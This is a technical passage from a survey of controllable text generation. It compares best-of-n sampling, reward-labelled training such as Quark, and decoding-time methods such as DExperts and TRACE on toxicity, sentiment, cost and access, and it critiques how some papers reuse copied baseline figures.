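Best-of-n sampling avoids unfinished text altogether. The model writes $n$ complete outputs, the reward function scores them, and the user gets the best one. If the reward is continuous and no two outputs tie, the arithmetic is the same for every reward function. Rank all of a prompt's possible outputs from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The average rank of the best of $n$ is

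$$\frac{n}{n+1}, \quad \text{with a KL divergence from the initial model of} \quad \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

A perfectly trained model conditioned on the top of five quantile labels would instead sample evenly from the top fifth, between ranks 0.8 and 1. Its samples would have an average rank of 0.90, and its KL divergence would be $\log 5$, or 1.61. The next table compares the two with the shared target, using rank as the reward.

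| Way of choosing | Average rank | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 5 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Shared target, same divergence as best of 5 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Exactly the top third | 0.83 | 1.10 |
| Exactly the top fifth | 0.90 | 1.61 |
| Best of 12 | 0.92 | 1.57 |
| Shared target, same divergence as the top fifth | 0.93 | 1.61 |

Keeping only the top fifth of samples yields higher reward than best-of-5 but moves twice as far from the initial model. At an equal distance, best-of-n achieves higher reward and comes very close to the theoretical optimum. A hard cut-off is wasteful because it ignores differences in reward among the texts it keeps and among those it discards.

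Using the label takes one sample instead of five or twelve. Best-of-5 also doesn't guarantee a minimum reward, since all five samples miss the top fifth 33% of the time. A real labelled model will sometimes miss it too, because it has only learned an approximation.

Best-of-n often fails when the model rarely writes the kind of text we want. If 90% of the continuations of a nasty prompt are toxic, then with n = 5 all five samples are toxic 59% of the time. A labelled model may do better on such a prompt because it has learned from other prompts what a harmless continuation looks like.

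### Quark's benchmark results

In 2022, Lu and colleagues compared Quark with decoding-time methods, using GPT-2 Large throughout. The last column of the table gives results on story openings from a creative-writing collection that Quark was not trained on.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Average maximum toxicity, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.31 | 0.572 |
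| PPLM | 0.520 | 51.8% | 32.58 | 0.544 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.21 | 0.442 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.03 | 0.261 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.41 | 0.343 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.27 | 0.234 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.47 | 0.193 |

Lu and colleagues ran PPO themselves but copied the other baselines' results from Liu and colleagues' 2021 paper, which makes the perplexity column misleading, as explained earlier. Quark and PPO also had an advantage on toxicity because they trained on scores from Perspective, the tool used to test them, while DExperts learned from comments that people had labelled. PPO is the only baseline with the same training signal as Quark, and the gap between the two is small.

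In the second experiment, the methods had to steer text towards a given sentiment. Liu and colleagues had chosen negative prompts that GPT-2 continued negatively every time, and positive prompts that it continued positively at least 24 times out of 25.

| Method | Negative prompts turned positive | Neutral prompts turned positive | Positive prompts turned negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.9% |
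| PPLM | 8.7% | 52.7% | 10.3% |
| GeDi | 26.8% | 86.0% | 60.4% |
| DExperts | 36.4% | 94.5% | 64.0% |
| PPO | 43.1% | 94.1% | 67.8% |
| Quark | 46.6% | 95.0% | 72.5% |

The best three methods score almost the same on neutral prompts. They differ more when the prompt's sentiment is opposite to the target, and even Quark fails on more than half of the negative prompts. Here, too, the evaluation appears to use the same classifier that supplied Quark's reward.

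Lu and colleagues list a copied perplexity of 25.83 for DExperts when it steers towards positive text, but the original paper reports 45.83. This apparent typing error favours DExperts. Compared with plain GPT-2 in each method's own study, DExperts raised perplexity by 57% and Quark by 27%.

Differences in toxicity were smaller in the human ratings than in the classifier's scores. On prompts from the toxicity test, raters found Quark's text less toxic than DExperts' in 14% of comparisons and more toxic in 10%. They found it less toxic than PPO's in 12% and more toxic in 12%. Lu and colleagues nevertheless write that raters found Quark less toxic than every baseline.

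Raters also split 12% to 12% between Quark and the model with further training on non-toxic text, although that model's toxicity probability is ten times as high. This is probably because a rater sees one continuation from each model, and most of those are harmless, while the automatic measure uses the worst of 25. An even split in this test therefore can't show that two models are equally safe. On the story openings, raters did prefer Quark to PPO, 15% to 8%.

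The human results on sentiment are clearer. Raters found Quark's text more positive than DExperts' text in 32% of comparisons and less positive in 18%. The figures against PPO were 16% and 6%.

### TRACE and other users of the old figures

Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, compute the average over all endings exactly, but only for a simplified copy of the language model. The copy is a hidden Markov model, which moves between 4,096 hidden states according to fixed probabilities. Each state has its own probabilities for the next word. Given the current state, the earlier words have no influence on what comes next.

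The classifier has to be simple as well. It gives every word in the vocabulary a weight between 0 and 1, and a text's score is the product of its words' weights:

$$P(a \mid y) = \prod_i w(y_i).$$

If an insult has a weight of 0.2 and ordinary words have a weight of 1, a text with two insults scores 0.04. TRACE works backwards from the end of the text, calculating the expected product of the remaining weights for each hidden state and number of remaining words. It does this once and stores the results. During generation, it only has to estimate which states the text is probably in, look up the stored values and multiply the language model's probabilities accordingly. This adds about 10% to the generation time.

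A classifier that multiplies word weights can't distinguish "not stupid" from "stupid". Weng and colleagues measured how well such a classifier reproduces Perspective's scores and found an error of 0.386, compared with 0.007 for a neural network. TRACE worked well anyway, perhaps because the toxicity of a 20-token continuation depends mostly on single words.

| Model and method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Distinct two-word sequences |
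|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, plain | 0.385 | 25.4% | 0.87 |
| GPT-2 Large, DPO | 0.180 | 2.6% | 0.76 |
| GPT-2 Large, TRACE | 0.187 | 2.6% | 0.87 |
| Gemma 2B, plain | 0.359 | 23% | 0.86 |
| Gemma 2B, DPO | 0.222 | 6% | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2B, TRACE | 0.189 | 2% | 0.86 |

On GPT-2 Large, TRACE matched DPO on toxicity and kept more variety in its outputs. On Google's Gemma 2B, its outputs were also less toxic than DPO's, but GPT-4o mini rated them less fluent, at 3.72 against 3.94 on a scale of 1 to 5.

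Weng and colleagues also claim that TRACE beats Quark, PPO and DExperts, but they copied those methods' results from older papers. Plain GPT-2's average maximum toxicity was 0.385 in their own measurement and 0.527 in 2021, so the scorer was giving much lower scores by the time they used it. As a result, PPLM's copied 0.520 makes it look far more toxic than the plain model it was supposed to improve. When the ALT team rescored Quark's text in 2023, its average maximum toxicity was 0.148 and its toxicity probability 1.8%. TRACE's best version, with an extra adjustment to sharpen control, reached 0.163 and 1.6%. The scorer may have changed again between 2023 and 2025, but these figures are not evidence that TRACE reduces toxicity more than Quark.

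They also discount Quark's perplexity of 12.47 as a likely sign of repetitive text, because it is far below the 25.57 they measured for plain GPT-2. In Lu and colleagues' own measurements, however, plain GPT-2 scored 11.31, so Quark had raised perplexity.

Han and colleagues compared LM-Steer with the same copied baselines. They report an average maximum toxicity of 0.249 on GPT-2 Large, but they also copied the figure for plain GPT-2, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the scorer. The comparison with LoRA, which fine-tunes a small number of added weights, is fairer because they ran LoRA themselves. It scored 0.365.

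Han and colleagues also asked four students to compare 50 outputs from LM-Steer with outputs from each of three other systems. Against DExperts, LM-Steer's text was less toxic in 24% of the judgements and more toxic in 19.5%, and the rest were ties. They call LM-Steer significantly less toxic than the baselines, but this difference is nine judgements out of 200, which could easily be chance.

All of these are small models by current standards. In the most recent comparison of guidance with training, the molecule experiment by Peysakhovich and Berman described earlier, reinforcement learning performed better on average, but that model was also small. None of these studies tested the methods on a frontier model, where safety training and a carefully written prompt may already provide much of the control.

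### Combining training with decoding

A developer can combine the two approaches, most simply by sampling several outputs under the top label and returning the best. If the label worked perfectly and covered the top fifth of outputs, the best of five such samples would have an average rank of 0.97. The initial model would need 29 samples to match that. With Peysakhovich and Berman's labelled model, taking the best of 16 outputs raised the share of requested properties that the output had from just over 95% to nearly 100%.

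Inference-time policy adapters, which Ximing Lu and other members of the Quark team introduced in 2023, are meant for models that are too large or too private to train. The developer trains a small model, the adapter, with reinforcement learning and multiplies its next-token probabilities by those of the large model:

$$\tilde p(v) \;\propto\; p_{\text{large}}(v)\; p_{\text{adapter}}(v).$$

The large model's weights stay frozen. The formula resembles that of DExperts, but an expert in DExperts is trained on its own to imitate suitable text, whereas the adapter learns from the reward for the combined output. The adapter can therefore learn to intervene only where the large model would go wrong.

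A small reward-labelled model could also replace both the expert and the anti-expert in DExperts. The developer would divide the small model's token probabilities under the top label by those under the bottom label and use the ratio to steer a larger model with the same vocabulary. Only the small model would need training, and the user could adjust the steering strength through $\alpha$. The ratio would be reliable only while the large model's text resembled the small model's training text. Classifier-free guidance, covered earlier, uses labels in much the same way within a single model.

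Developers can also train a model to reproduce the effects of control at decoding time. RAFT trains a model on its own best-of-n outputs, and Peysakhovich and Berman train a model to imitate its own guided predictions. The developer does the extra computation during training, and users then get most of the benefit with ordinary decoding.

### Cost, access and reliability

| Method | Time per output (plain generation = 1) | What a new goal requires | Access needed |
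|---|---|---|---|
| Quark | 1 | New samples, scores and training, about 100 GPU-hours for toxicity | Weights |
| TRACE | 1.1 | About 10 seconds of training, after 20 hours once per language model | Samples and next-token probabilities |
| DExperts | 2.0 to 3.6 | Two fine-tuned models, from minutes to 16 hours | Next-token probabilities |
| FaRMA | 2.5 | A new reward model | Next-token probabilities |
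| GeDi | 2.9 | A new guide model, about 5 hours | Next-token probabilities |
| Best-of-n | $n$, partly in parallel | A different reward function | Finished outputs |
| PPLM | 270 | A small classifier | Hidden states and gradients |

The times come from different studies and hardware, so only large differences are informative. Estimates can vary widely even for the same method. Weng and colleagues say PPLM takes 40 times as long as plain generation, while the runtimes that Liu and colleagues published imply it takes 270 times as long.

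Training saves time overall if the developer generates enough text. The largest version of DExperts took about 16 hours to train for toxicity and adds 0.24 seconds to each 20-token continuation. Quark took 100 hours to train, but would take less total time than DExperts after roughly 1.3 million continuations, only about five times the 250,000 needed for one run of the toxicity test. Compared with TRACE, which adds less than 0.01 seconds, Quark would need around 30 million continuations to save time. FAST's speed advantage over GeDi, described earlier, also favours training when traffic is heavy.

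Control at decoding time is more practical when the goal changes, because a company whose customers each want a different style can't train a model for 100 GPU-hours for each one. Weng and colleagues adapted TRACE to 76 fictional and historical characters in about three seconds each. Their evidence that the characters were convincing is weak, because they used the same classifier to steer the text and to grade it. Their better result was combining two goals without further training, by multiplying the word weights. Text steered to be both political and non-toxic scored 0.344 for political content, twice the original level, and its average maximum toxicity was 0.190, almost the same as with toxicity control alone.

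Peysakhovich and Berman point out that prefix scorers are less flexible because each new reward function requires a new scorer. Labelled models with several attributes, such as SteerLM and Rewards-in-Context, can serve many users after one training run if the developer chose the right attributes beforehand.

Decoding-time methods usually make it easier to adjust the strength of control. In tests by Liu and colleagues, varying the strength parameter $\alpha$ between −3.4 and 3.4 shifted DExperts' output smoothly from negative to positive, and perplexity rose as the control became stronger. Quark offers only as many settings as it has labels, and the labels' meaning drifts during training.

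For someone who uses a model through a company's interface, the choice of method may depend on what access the company provides. Best-of-n needs only finished outputs. DExperts, GeDi and prefix scorers need the probabilities of at least the most likely next tokens, and Quark needs the weights or a fine-tuning service that permits this kind of training. Once the weights are public, users can leave out decoding-time control as easily as they can leave out the top reward label.

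Because best-of-$n$ scores the finished text, the system can try again or return nothing if no sample reaches a minimum score. A labelled model, like a model guided by DExperts, does not by itself indicate when an output has missed the target. A developer can add such a check to any method with one call to the reward function per output, although the user then can't read the text while the model is writing it. The check is only as reliable as the reward function, and as $n$ grows, best-of-$n$ becomes more likely to select texts that the function overrates.

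Reward-labelled training is the natural choice for a developer who has the model's weights, a stable goal and heavy traffic, particularly if many prompts steer the model away from that goal. TRACE is better for filtering abusive words across several attributes, because single words carry most of the information and changing its weights takes seconds. Token-by-token guidance has little information to use when a text can be judged only once it is complete, as with a mathematical proof or a computer program. If a reliable checker exists and the model succeeds at least occasionally, best-of-n is the easiest method to set up, and its samples can later be added to the training data.
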